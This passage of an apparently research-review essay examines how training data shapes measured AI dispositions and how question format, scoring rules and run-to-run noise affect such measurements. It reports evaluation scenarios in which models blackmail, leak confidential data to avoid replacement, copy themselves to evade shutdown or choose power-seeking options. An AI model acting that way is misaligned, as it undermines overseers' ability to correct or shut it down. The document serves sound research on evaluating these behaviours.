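The alignment documents lowered the rate by 36 points on the article questions and by 34 points on the textbook questions, so nearly all of the effect carried over to new scenarios. The misalignment documents raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions.

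Filtering lowered the rate by 14 and 18 points, but the reason is less clear. The researchers designed the keyword list to miss as little as possible, and technical terms such as "machine learning" were among its most common triggers. Filtering therefore removed a lot of ordinary writing about computing along with the stories of hostile machines. Poor comprehension alone would normally move the filtered model's score towards 50%, not away from it. But a model trained on little text about AI might still choose whichever option sounds more honest, which would also lower its score.

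The content of the added text mattered more than its quantity. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues midtrained a model on 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion. This worked much less well than midtraining on about 500 million tokens of the scenario documents. The scenario documents barely changed the models' scores on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness, so a corpus can have a very large effect on one disposition and almost none on another.

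Ordinary ablation models also lack the billion tokens of multiple-choice practice that these models had in midtraining. Because models must answer the test with a letter, a developer who gave it to ordinary ablation models might find a much smaller gap even if the documents had changed the models' tendencies just as much. Adding the same practice questions to every recipe could avoid this.

### What one run per recipe can support

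Tice and colleagues report standard errors of about 2 points or less, but these cover only variation across the eight prompt formats and leave out variation between training runs. The researchers did not repeat runs, citing the cost and reports that training is stable across seeds.

We can still work out how noisy training would have to be to explain each gap. If two corpora have the same effect and runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, two single runs will differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.8σ, 95% of the time. Dividing a gap by 2.8 gives the σ that would put the gap at the edge of that range. For the article questions, this σ is about 13 points for the alignment documents, 5 for filtering and 2.2 for the misalignment documents.

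Chang and colleagues' refusal data imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between pretraining runs, though this is only a rough guide because it comes from smaller models and a different test. By this standard, the effect of the alignment documents is far too large to be chance, and the effect of filtering probably is too. However, the 6-point increase from the misalignment documents could easily be chance.

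The models' capability scores are a reason to be more cautious about filtering. After assistant training, the model with alignment documents scored 55% on PIQA and 74% on ARC Easy, while the unfiltered model scored 66% and 85%. However, a model trained on alignment documents with the *filtered* corpus scored 66% and 84%, so the documents alone don't explain the drop. Tice and colleagues suggest that a different data order may have contributed. If chance caused the drop, single runs in this experiment can differ by more than 10 points on one test, not much less than the effect of filtering.

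Other models in the study provide better evidence than the error bars. The researchers took the unfiltered model's pretraining checkpoint and added synthetic documents only during midtraining. They also trained the finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. All these models share a pretraining run with the unfiltered model, so its seed can't explain the differences between them.

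| When the documents were added | Misaligned choices with alignment documents | With misalignment documents |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 9% | 51% |
| Only in midtraining | 6% | 67% |
| Only in the last billion tokens | 1% | 74% |

These figures are for the article questions, on which the unfiltered model made misaligned choices 45% of the time. Adding misalignment documents late raised that rate by 22 to 29 points, which makes it much more likely that the documents have a real effect. The evidence for the alignment documents is stronger still, because all six models that received them, including three trained on filtered data, made misaligned choices on fewer than 10% of the article questions.

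The late additions used less than a tenth of the synthetic text given to models that received it throughout. Base models therefore seem to be influenced more by the text they are trained on last, but this is not the whole explanation. The misalignment rate of the model that received misalignment documents throughout fell sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though those documents still made up the same share of its data. The researchers could not explain this drop. The late additions probably overstate the effect a developer would see when comparing web corpora, because discussion of AI in a web corpus is spread across all of pretraining.

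Assistant training reduced most of the differences. With no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), the unfiltered model made misaligned choices on 35% of the article questions and the filtered model on 31%, so the effect of filtering shrank from 14 points to 4. The model with misalignment documents throughout made misaligned choices on 27%, fewer than the unfiltered model. Only the effect of the alignment documents remained large, at 22 points.

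### Later studies of added documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. One version trained on about 340 million tokens of the alignment documents, another on the same amount of misalignment documents, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics and code, with no safety training. There was one run for each version.

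On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and every version chose the aligned action more often than the original models had. The effect mostly disappeared on tests that were less like the documents. On five of seven chat tests, the versions with alignment and misalignment documents scored about the same. The alignment version did better on a blackmail scenario, and the misalignment version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

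Both versions trained on documents did at least as well as the third version on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment, whether the AI in it behaves well or badly, may make the subject more salient to the model. But the third version received no extra text, so the additional training itself may also have had an effect. Training another version on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would have helped separate these explanations. The study also changed the model, the amount of text and the later training at once, so we can't tell which change made the original effect smaller.

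*Model Spec Midtraining*, an Anthropic study (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026), repeated its training with four seeds. It trained models on documents discussing a "model spec", a written description of how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on conversations that follow the spec. In the main test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can take harmful actions to prevent this, such as leaking confidential data. Across the four seeds, the documents and fine-tuning together lowered the average rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, both with 32 billion parameters.

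The documents produced only part of this reduction. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written-out reasoning, without the documents, gave rates of 48% and 14% in the two models. The combination's rates were lower than these by 43 and 7 points, respectively. The size of a data effect therefore depends a lot on what else the developer does. In a smaller experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also with four seeds, the documents determined which of two values the model inferred from identical fine-tuning data about cheese preferences.

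The four seeds make these results more reliable than those from single runs, but every run started from an already pretrained model, so the error bars don't include variation from pretraining. Li and colleagues used only one seed to test how the results change with the amount of fine-tuning data.

Later training can also undo a large effect. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones favouring profit, their largest model's rate of charter choices fell from 90% to 13%.

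### Effects in models closer to ablation size

The models in these studies are much larger than a typical ablation model. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion. They added comments to about 10% of the documents. These were short evaluations of the content against a written set of values, written in the first person, and they made up about 0.55% of the tokens. Some models received the comments throughout pretraining and others only at the end, but both groups trained on exactly the same tokens.

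The researchers gave all the models the same assistant training, then measured how often each preferred the risky option in two-option dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. Models that had received the comments throughout preferred it less often than those that had received them only at the end. The difference was about 4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 19 at the larger scale. A developer comparing one run of each kind could easily have dismissed the 4-point difference as noise. The larger models also trained on five times as much text, so the increase may not be due to model size.

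Tice and colleagues found that late documents had the greatest effect, which seems to conflict with the advantage of starting early. This may be partly because they measured that effect in base models, using questions closely related to the documents. After assistant training, their models made misaligned choices 13% of the time with alignment documents throughout, 24% with documents only in midtraining and 15% with documents only at the end, so adding documents late no longer had an advantage.

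*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, an earlier report by Minder, Jiao and colleagues on the 1.7-billion-parameter models, shows how a percentage can make an effect sound larger than it is. The comments in the pretraining data reduced the average success rate of attempts to get around the model's refusals by 63%, but the rate fell only roughly 3 points, from about 4.6% to 1.7%. The benefit disappeared when assistant training opened the assistant's turn with a different marker from the one that introduced the comments in pretraining. Removing harmful documents from the corpus made the models no safer than ordinary pretraining did.

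*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports an effect of pretraining data in a model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers took a model partway through pretraining, after about 50 billion tokens, and made two copies. They trained one on another 500 million tokens of web text and the other on 500 million tokens of safety text. Both copies then received the same assistant training, with three seeds. In the second stage of that training, the refusal rate fell by 18.2 points in the web copy and by 10.5 points in the safety copy.

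The 7.7-point difference had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across the three seeds. With so few seeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 16 points. The safety copy lost less on every refusal test, which makes a real effect more likely. But it also began the second stage with a lower refusal rate, so the two copies ended up less than 7.7 points apart. Both copies came from one pretraining run, and the seeds varied only the assistant training.

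### Added documents, filtering and ordinary corpora

The table compares these results with the difference between ordinary web corpora. The tests and models differ, so only large gaps between rows are informative.

| Change in the data | Model size | Measure | Size of effect | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment documents added throughout (Tice and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Misaligned choices | 34 to 36 points | None |
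| AI-related text filtered out (Tice and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Misaligned choices | 14 to 18 points | None |
| Safety text in the last 1% of tokens (*Similar Models Learn Differently*) | 1 billion | Fall in refusal rate | 8 points | Three seeds for assistant training |
| Misalignment documents added throughout (Tice and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Misaligned choices | 0 to 6 points | None |
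| One ordinary recipe exchanged for another (Chang and colleagues) | 1 billion | Non-refusal rate | About 4 points for a typical pair | Three pretraining runs per recipe |

Documents written to change a particular disposition can have by far the largest effect, though the misalignment documents did not. Filtering probably has the second-largest effect, but that effect was large only for AI-related text, was measured by comparing single runs, and mostly disappeared after assistant training. Ordinary differences between web corpora have the smallest effect. Even among all 25 recipes that Chang and colleagues tested, the two most different would be only about 14 points apart if the averages were normally distributed.

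This order makes sense if a model learns most from examples of something its data otherwise lacks. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish model with 151 million parameters whose developers repeatedly revised its training examples. When they added a type of example that had been missing, the model's score on one refusal test rose from 34 to 64 out of 64 and stayed there across seeds. Other changes were hard to distinguish from chance. On a test of the model's identity, three models trained on the same data with different seeds failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials. Large web corpora rarely lack a type of text, so exchanging one corpus for another mostly changes the proportions of each type.

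The filtering result gives a rough idea of how much such a change could matter for AI-related dispositions. Removing almost all AI-related text lowered the misalignment rate on the article questions by 14 points. If the effect is proportional to the amount removed, a corpus with a fifth less of this text would lower the rate by about 3 points, which is close to the noise between runs. The effect may not be proportional, and tone also matters, since adding a small amount of text about well-behaved AI had a larger effect than removing almost all AI-related text. Models trained on two corpora with equal amounts of AI-related text could therefore differ by more than 3 points if that text came mainly from technical manuals in one corpus and science fiction in the other.

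## How much the wording and format of a question change the score

Two ordinary web corpora may differ by only a few points on a disposition test. Changing the layout of the questions can move a score by more than that, even when the words stay the same. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on tests of ability. The study varied spacing, capital letters, the punctuation after labels such as "Passage" and the style of numbering, and tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between a model's best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points. For the base model LLaMA-2-13B, the gap reached 76 points.

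Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either the 13- or the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under a different layout 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. Adding more questions in the same layout would not have revealed the reversal.

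### How the form of a question affects the answer

Anything in the prompt can change what a base model is likely to write next. The cue (the words just before the answer) is an obvious example. "Answer:" makes a quiz-style reply likely, and "The system decided to" makes a verb likely.

The tester also decides whether the model sees the options. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) distinguishes three scoring methods. Symbol scoring lists the options with letters and compares the probabilities of the letters. Hybrid scoring shows the same list but compares the probabilities of the options' full text. Cloze scoring shows no list and compares the options as continuations of the question. The order of the options therefore matters in symbol and hybrid scoring but not in cloze scoring.

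When the full text of each option is scored, the score also depends on the option's length and how common its words are. Suppose the options in the invented item about a backup system are "allow the shutdown" (four tokens) and "copy itself to another server before midnight" (eight tokens). The table gives invented natural log-probabilities, where a number closer to zero means a more probable text.

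| Scoring rule | Allow | Copy | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −8.0 | −14.4 | Allow |
| Average per token | −2.0 | −1.8 | Copy |
| Total minus the total after a neutral prompt | −8.0 + 10.0 = 2.0 | −14.4 + 15.5 = 1.1 | Allow |

Averaging removes most of the advantage that the total gives to short options, but it can favour long ones whose later words are easy to predict. The last rule comes from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). A model divides its probability among all the ways of expressing an idea, so an option with rare wording scores badly even if its meaning fits. In the paper's example, a person wants to submerge himself in water and "whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but "bathtub", which is more common and isn't on the list, takes some of the probability. The rule corrects for this by subtracting the option's log-probability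 after a short neutral prompt.

The choice of rule can change the score a lot. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 17% with totals, 27% with averages and 43% with Holtzman and colleagues' correction. Picking the option that was most probable without the question scored 10%, well below the 25% expected by chance, so the wrong answers tended to have more common wording. A tester can run the same check on a disposition test by removing the scenarios, since any preference that remains comes from the wording of the options.

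No single scoring rule works best on every test. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared four rules on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Correcting for the neutral prompt worked best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, while dividing by the number of characters worked best for all 15 on HellaSwag. On a capability test, a developer can choose the rule that gives the highest accuracy, but a disposition test has no accuracy to guide the choice, so the tester should fix the rule before seeing the results.

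### One item in two orders and with two cues

Now suppose the item has lettered options, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and copying is option A. The model gives the letter A a probability of 28% and B 17%, and the rest goes to other tokens. Copying's share of the two options' combined probability is therefore 28/45, or 62%, and its log-odds, the natural logarithm of 28/17, are 0.5. When the tester swaps the options, A gets 33% and B 9%. Copying is now option B, so its share falls to 21% and its log-odds to −1.3. The table also includes a second cue, "The system chooses option".

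| Cue | Copying is A | Copying is B | Average log-odds | Share at that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | 62% (0.5) | 21% (−1.3) | −0.4 | 40% |
| "The system chooses option" | 62% (0.5) | 48% (−0.1) | 0.2 | 55% |

Let t be the log-odds of copying without any preference for A, and let b be the amount that the model adds to whichever option is A. The log-odds are t + b when copying is option A and t − b when it is option B, so their average is t and half their difference is b. For "Answer:", t is −0.4 and b is 0.9. For the other cue, t is 0.2 and b is 0.3. Averaging the two orders removes b if the preference is the same size in both. Averaging the percentages instead gives almost the same result here, 42% and 55%.

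Swapping the options changes both their letters and their positions, so it doesn't matter whether the letter or the position causes the preference. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes disagreement among researchers about the cause and direction of the preference, but not about whether it is large. The effect of the cue, which moved t from −0.4 to 0.2, is harder to remove. No opposite cue exists that would cancel it, so the tester can only average over several cues.

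Counting answers doesn't distinguish between the cues, because with either one the model chooses A in both orders. The item then scores 1 in one order and 0 in the other, for an average of 50%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) calls this a flip. It shows that when every option appears equally often in each position, the unevenness of a model's letter choices equals the share of items that flip multiplied by how unevenly the model chooses letters on those items. Suppose 40% of two-option items flip, and the model chooses A in both orders on three quarters of them and B in both orders on the rest. It then chooses A on 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 75% = 60% of all questions. This is 10 points above an even split, or 40% of the 25-point excess among the items that flip.

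Flips also narrow the range of possible disposition scores. A flipped item always contributes one half, so the score equals the share of items on which the model chooses the power-seeking action in both orders, plus half the flip rate. If 70% of items flip, the score must fall between 35% and 65% whatever the model's tendencies. Researchers can report the flip rate for any disposition test, because calculating it doesn't require the items to have right answers.

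The flip rate is probably high in ablation models, because less accurate models tend to flip more often. Ok and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy across 41 models and 12 benchmarks. Flips were most common where the two leading options had similar probabilities, even among questions that a model always got wrong.

### Shifts that cancel and shifts that don't

A preference for A does little harm to a comparison if every model has it equally. But suppose two models both have a t of −0.4, while b is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. If copying is always option A, they score 62% and 43%, so the first looks much more inclined to copy itself. If copying is always option B, they score 21% and 38%, and the ranking reverses. Averaging over both orders gives 42% and 40%.

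When a cue shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount, the differences between models stay the same in log-odds but can change in percentage points. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 10% to only 23%. The gap between the two models grows from 40 to 50 points, although their order stays the same.

The same change in format often affects models differently. Sclar and colleagues found that layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), reversing the answer options on a depression questionnaire significantly lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model but slightly raised those of a Qwen model.

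In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) corrected a model's preference for particular labels, such as "Yes" or "B", by subtracting each label's average log-probability over a small set of calibration questions. When they applied one model's correction to another model in the same family, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 105 of 1,008 cases. When they moved a correction between prompt formats, it worked in 65 of 624 cases. A tester therefore has to estimate the preference separately for each model and format.

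These models differ in size, training data or assistant training, so the results don't show how much two runs of the same recipe differ in their response to wording. Testing the released DataDecide models on several wordings of the same items would give an estimate.

### Why wording error bars leave out training

An error bar calculated from several wordings, such as Tice and colleagues' eight formats, leaves out the effect of the model's seed, because the seed shifts the score equally in every wording. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across eight wordings, their average has a standard error of 1.1. If they also have a standard deviation of 2.7 points across runs, as Chang and colleagues' refusal data imply, the full standard error is √(1.1² + 2.7²), or 2.9. An error bar based on wordings alone would be little more than a third as wide as it should be.

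The same error bar can also be too wide for comparing two models, because it includes shifts in score that the wording causes in both. The tester can remove these shared shifts by subtracting one model's score from the other's for each wording and computing the error bar from the spread of the differences. The new error bar still doesn't account for variation from retraining.

The number of questions is also a poor guide to the noise between seeds. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting weights. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.21 points, less than half the standard error of about 0.47 from the limited number of questions. On MMLU with lettered options, the standard deviation was 0.57 points, larger than the standard error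 of 0.37. These models all saw the data in the same order, so runs that also change the data order might vary more.

### Letters and full text in small base models

The lettered format seems to explain the noise on MMLU. At the end of training, Madaan and colleagues' models scored 26% on the lettered questions, about the same as guessing. On the same questions in cloze form, the models scored 37%, and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.49 to 0.12 points. The cloze score also rose steadily during training, while the lettered score showed almost no trend.

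In a separate run with a model of about 13 billion parameters, the lettered score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and then overtook the cloze score. Most ablation models train on far less text, so they will probably score poorly on the lettered format unless their corpus teaches it.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) provides the closest evidence on questions without right answers at ablation size. The researchers put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, on subjects such as sex and health insurance, to 43 models, the smallest with 110 million parameters. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer strongly favoured the letter A. When the researchers averaged over the possible orders of the answers, base models of every size divided their probability almost equally among the answers, and the apparent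 differences between models largely disappeared.

A developer who tested recipes with the answer options in only one order could mistake a stronger tendency to pick option A for a difference in disposition. Averaging over orders would prevent that mistake, but might leave every recipe's score near 50%. Scores for some other dispositions may not end up there, since nothing in particular would lead a base model to report one sex or income over another.

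Newer base models can still have strong label preferences. Bhatt and Ivanova's results imply that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to about 91% of a set of simple reading questions, even though the correct answer was "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the other half. Its accuracy was 59%, which rose to 88% after the correction. The version with assistant training scored 87% without it. The 12 models they tested, all with at least 3 billion parameters, generally leaned towards "No", and the bias was usually stronger in smaller models and in base models. If "No" always means declining a harmful request, this preference could make a base model look safer than it is. Writing half the items so that "Yes" means declining would balance the effect.

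Some prompt noise also appears to come from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven models with assistant training. When they scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities of the options, its accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote an answer and another language model judged it, the standard deviation fell to about 0.5 points. The same change in scoring raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

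This remedy requires a model that can write usable answers, and the experiment included no open model smaller than 7 billion parameters. Individual answers also remained less stable than the averages. Human graders checked 50 questions from each of six benchmarks and found that, for 27% of the questions, changing the template changed whether the answer was correct.

Free-text answers can also measure a different tendency than multiple-choice answers do. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral-7B was the most biased of three models when choosing from fixed options and the least biased when writing freely. Both results could be accurate, because a model that picks a stereotyped sentence from a list may rarely write one unprompted. On a capability test, by contrast, right answers help show which format works better.

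### Personality and values questionnaires

Much of the evidence on how wording affects measured tendencies comes from questionnaires designed for people. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave two personality questionnaires to open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. The models rated 71 statements on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers repeated the test with the statements in 250 different orders. They turned off random sampling in this experiment, so the variation came from the changes in order.

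Ratings were steadier in larger models, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 points on the 5-point scale. Part of the improvement may be a ceiling effect, because larger models gave more extreme ratings and a rating already at 5 can only move down. Rewriting the questions to suit language models didn't make the answers steadier.

The order mattered partly because each model answered all the statements in one conversation, where earlier answers can affect later ones. Including this history greatly increased variability in models below 50 billion parameters, while larger models became more consistent. Anyone testing small models should therefore put each item in a fresh prompt. Paraphrasing significantly increased variation beyond that from reordering in only the four models with at least 50 billion parameters. This doesn't show that smaller models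 are insensitive to paraphrasing, since reordering alone had already made their answers more variable.

In most other comparisons, larger models are steadier. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, made ten kinds of change to World Values Survey questions and tested nine models on them. The larger models were generally more robust, but paraphrasing still affected them all. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a review, describes the same trend in Google's Flan-PaLM models from 8 to 540 billion parameters. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), the variance of agreeableness scores was 9.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.7 for the much larger DeepSeek model.

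*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) is an exception, as it found no consistent trend with size among Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Tosato and colleagues tested only models with assistant training, so their results don't directly describe base models. Still, the overall trend suggests that ablation models' scores will be among the least steady when the wording or format changes.

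Rupprecht and colleagues also found that all nine models favoured the last option, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for A. Because studies disagree about the direction of the bias, a tester can't rely on a fixed correction. Presenting each option equally often in every position works whichever option a model favours.

Sensitivity to wording also depends on what the questions are about. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared answers under two versions of the instructions that meant the same thing. Scores changed most on a questionnaire about moral values and were fairly stable on one about social dominance. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models are generally more reliable on personality than on political opinions. An estimate of prompt noise from a sycophancy test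 may therefore be wrong for a test of power-seeking.

### Choosing how to score the answers

Using both orders and several cues requires no extra training, so it should be the default, although eight paraphrases of one item shouldn't be counted as eight items. How the tester combines the answers matters too. Ok and colleagues compared correcting for a model's letter preferences with multiplying the probabilities each option gets in one order and in the reverse order. Both methods roughly halved the variation in accuracy caused by which letter was correct. Multiplying also removed about a third of the flips, while the correction removed almost none. But some of the items that multiplying stabilised settled on a wrong answer, so a steady answer doesn't show that the model understood the question.

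With two options, multiplying each option's probabilities from the two orders is equivalent to averaging the log-odds. This gives one answer per item however much the orders disagree, so flips can't be seen in the combined answers. A tester should therefore calculate the flip rate before combining the orders.

Full-text (cloze) scoring suits small base models but can put larger ones at a disadvantage. Madaan and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 79% on MMLU with answer letters and 61% with full-text scoring. Gu and colleagues' standard therefore allows full-text scoring for weaker models and letters for stronger ones. On a disposition test, changing the format between model sizes would make it impossible to tell whether size or format caused a difference in results. It is safer to score every size in full text and add letters as a second measure for the larger models.

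*ABCD* (2026) points out that cloze scoring needs a correction for length and gives no credit to other wordings with the same meaning. Options that match in length and vocabulary would reduce both problems. Holtzman and colleagues' correction for common wording needs particular care, because its "neutral" prompt may not be neutral. If the prompt mentions an AI system, and a corpus has trained a model to predict that AI systems copy themselves, the correction will subtract part of the disposition that the test is meant to measure. A prompt such as "Answer:" makes this less likely. The tester should also calculate the correction separately for each model, since a corpus full of server manuals could make words about copying more probable without strengthening a model's disposition to avoid shutdown.

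Probabilities are more sensitive than counts of correct answers. Madaan and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each kind of score by dividing the average score by the standard deviation between seeds. For MMLU with letters, the ratio rose from 52 to 348 when they replaced accuracy with a probability. But their models were guessing on this test, so the high ratio shows only that the score was repeatable. Heineman and colleagues' ratio is a better guide to whether a measure can separate recipes, because it uses the spread between different models.

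A probability can also change without any visible change in behaviour. Suppose one recipe gives the power-seeking action 20% of the two options' combined probability on every item, and another gives it 26%. The average share differs by 6 points, but the power-seeking action is the more probable option on 0% of items for both recipes. The models will behave identically if they always choose the more probable option, but if they choose at random according to the probabilities, the second will choose the power-seeking action more often.

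Even then, the model may be very unlikely to write either option as free text. If the options are full sentences, their combined probability might be less than one in a million. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes that other wordings cannot change the model's choice if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. Short answers can meet this condition, but long descriptions of an action almost never will. A tester who finds a difference only in the probabilities should therefore report the counts as well and, if the models write well enough, check whether the difference also appears in their own free text.

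## How many questions and how many training runs are needed

Once a developer has averaged a score over answer orders and cues, they have to write more questions or train more models to reduce the remaining noise, and both cost money. How many of each they need depends on the smallest difference between recipes they want to detect.

### The minimum detectable difference

Suppose the scores of two recipes differ by some observed amount with a standard error of SE. In the usual two-sided 5% test, the developer concludes that the recipes differ if the observed gap is larger than 1.96 SE, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. If the true gap is δ, the observed gap varies around δ and has an 80% chance of exceeding δ − 0.84 SE. To detect the true gap 80% of the time, the developer needs that point to lie on the threshold, so δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, and:

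minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × SE of the difference

A true gap of exactly this size still goes undetected one time in five. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the detectable gap takes four times as many items or runs, whichever causes the noise.

### Questions needed to compare two fixed models

The simplest case is comparing two finished models without accounting for how their scores would vary if they were retrained. If both score near 50%, each item has a variance of 0.25. When each model answers its own random set of n items, the variance of the difference is 0.5/n. Detecting a gap of 5 points takes 2.80² × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570 items per model.

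Miller recommends giving both models the same items and analysing the difference on each one. That difference is 0 when the models agree and +1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is roughly the share of items on which they disagree. If they disagree on a quarter of the items, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 780 items. A quarter is a reasonable guess for two-option items because it corresponds to the kappa of about 0.5 that van der Wal and colleagues found between seeds, though they measured it on tests of ability. If the models' answers were unrelated, they would disagree on half the items, and pairing would not reduce the number needed.

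Scoring by probabilities can further reduce the number of questions needed. In Miller's worked example, two models' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, which gives the paired difference a variance of 1/9. Detecting a 3-point gap then requires about 969 questions, and by the same formula a 5-point gap requires about 350. The reduction is smaller than these figures suggest if the gap in average probability is smaller than the gap in counts.

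When a model has to write its answers, sampling several per question removes some of the randomness. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Sampling more answers could not lower it below about 6.6 points, because the number of questions stays the same.

All these figures assume that the items are independent of one another. Items written from the same article or template usually aren't, because a model that misreads one is likely to misread the others. Miller handles this with clustered standard errors. For each group of related items, the calculation adds up the products of every pair of deviations from the average score:

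clustered SE = √(sum over groups of all products of pairs of deviations) / n

If the items in a group always have the same result, the group counts as one observation. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, which has a similar structure, the two standard errors differed by only 10%. A developer therefore has to calculate the correction for each test. To compare two models, the developer applies the same formula to the differences between their scores.

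### Runs needed to compare two recipes

A comparison of recipes also has to allow for retraining. With Chang and colleagues' standard error of 3.44 points for a single model's refusal score, the detectable gap with one run per recipe is 2.80 × 3.44 × √2, or about 13.6 points. With S runs per recipe, this figure falls by a factor of √S. The number of runs per recipe for a given gap is:

S = 2 × (2.80 × 3.44 / gap)²

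A 6-point gap takes about 6 runs per recipe and a 3.5-point gap about 16.

| Runs per recipe | Detectable gap if the noise is already known | Detectable gap if the noise is estimated from these runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 points | No estimate possible |
| 2 | 9.6 | About 19 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The middle column uses the normal approximation, which is too optimistic when a developer has only a few runs and no other information about the noise. With three runs per recipe, the standard deviation is estimated from six scores and could easily be far too low by chance. Student's t-test allows for this by raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors. A developer can avoid most of this increase by estimating the noise from DataDecide's released models, as long as the noise is similar across recipes.

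With one run per recipe, a developer would have only a 13% chance of detecting the typical gap of about 4 points between DataDecide's recipes. A measured gap would have to be at least 9.5 points, more than twice the true gap, to be statistically significant. A significant difference in a small experiment is therefore likely to be an overestimate.

Applying these estimates to other traits assumes that they are as noisy as refusal of harmful requests, but noise varies even within refusal. On harmless prompts, where refusing is a mistake, Chang and colleagues found a standard error of 4.51 points for a single model, which raises the detectable gap to about 18 points. The number of runs needed also depends on the judge. When they replaced the classifier WildGuard with Qwen3Guard, the standard deviation between recipes halved from 3.5 to 1.7 points, while the noise of a single model fell only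 from 3.4 to about 3.0. Detecting a gap of one standard deviation between recipes would take 16 runs per recipe with WildGuard and nearly 50 with Qwen3Guard.

Noise between runs may also not follow a normal distribution. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They calculated that for a 90% chance of detecting an effect, they would need about 11 runs of each version for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, which was more than they had the resources for in either case.

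Two of those scores are almost equal and the other is about 8 points lower. This looks more like an occasional failed run than normally distributed noise, though three runs are too few to tell. If one run in three did score 8 points low, two runs on identical data would differ by about 8 points 44% of the time. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which three training runs of one method scored 75%, 31% and 69% on a mathematics test. Their average is 58%, about 11 points from the nearest score. Both examples concern ability rather than dispositions, but they are a good reason to publish every run's score along with the average.

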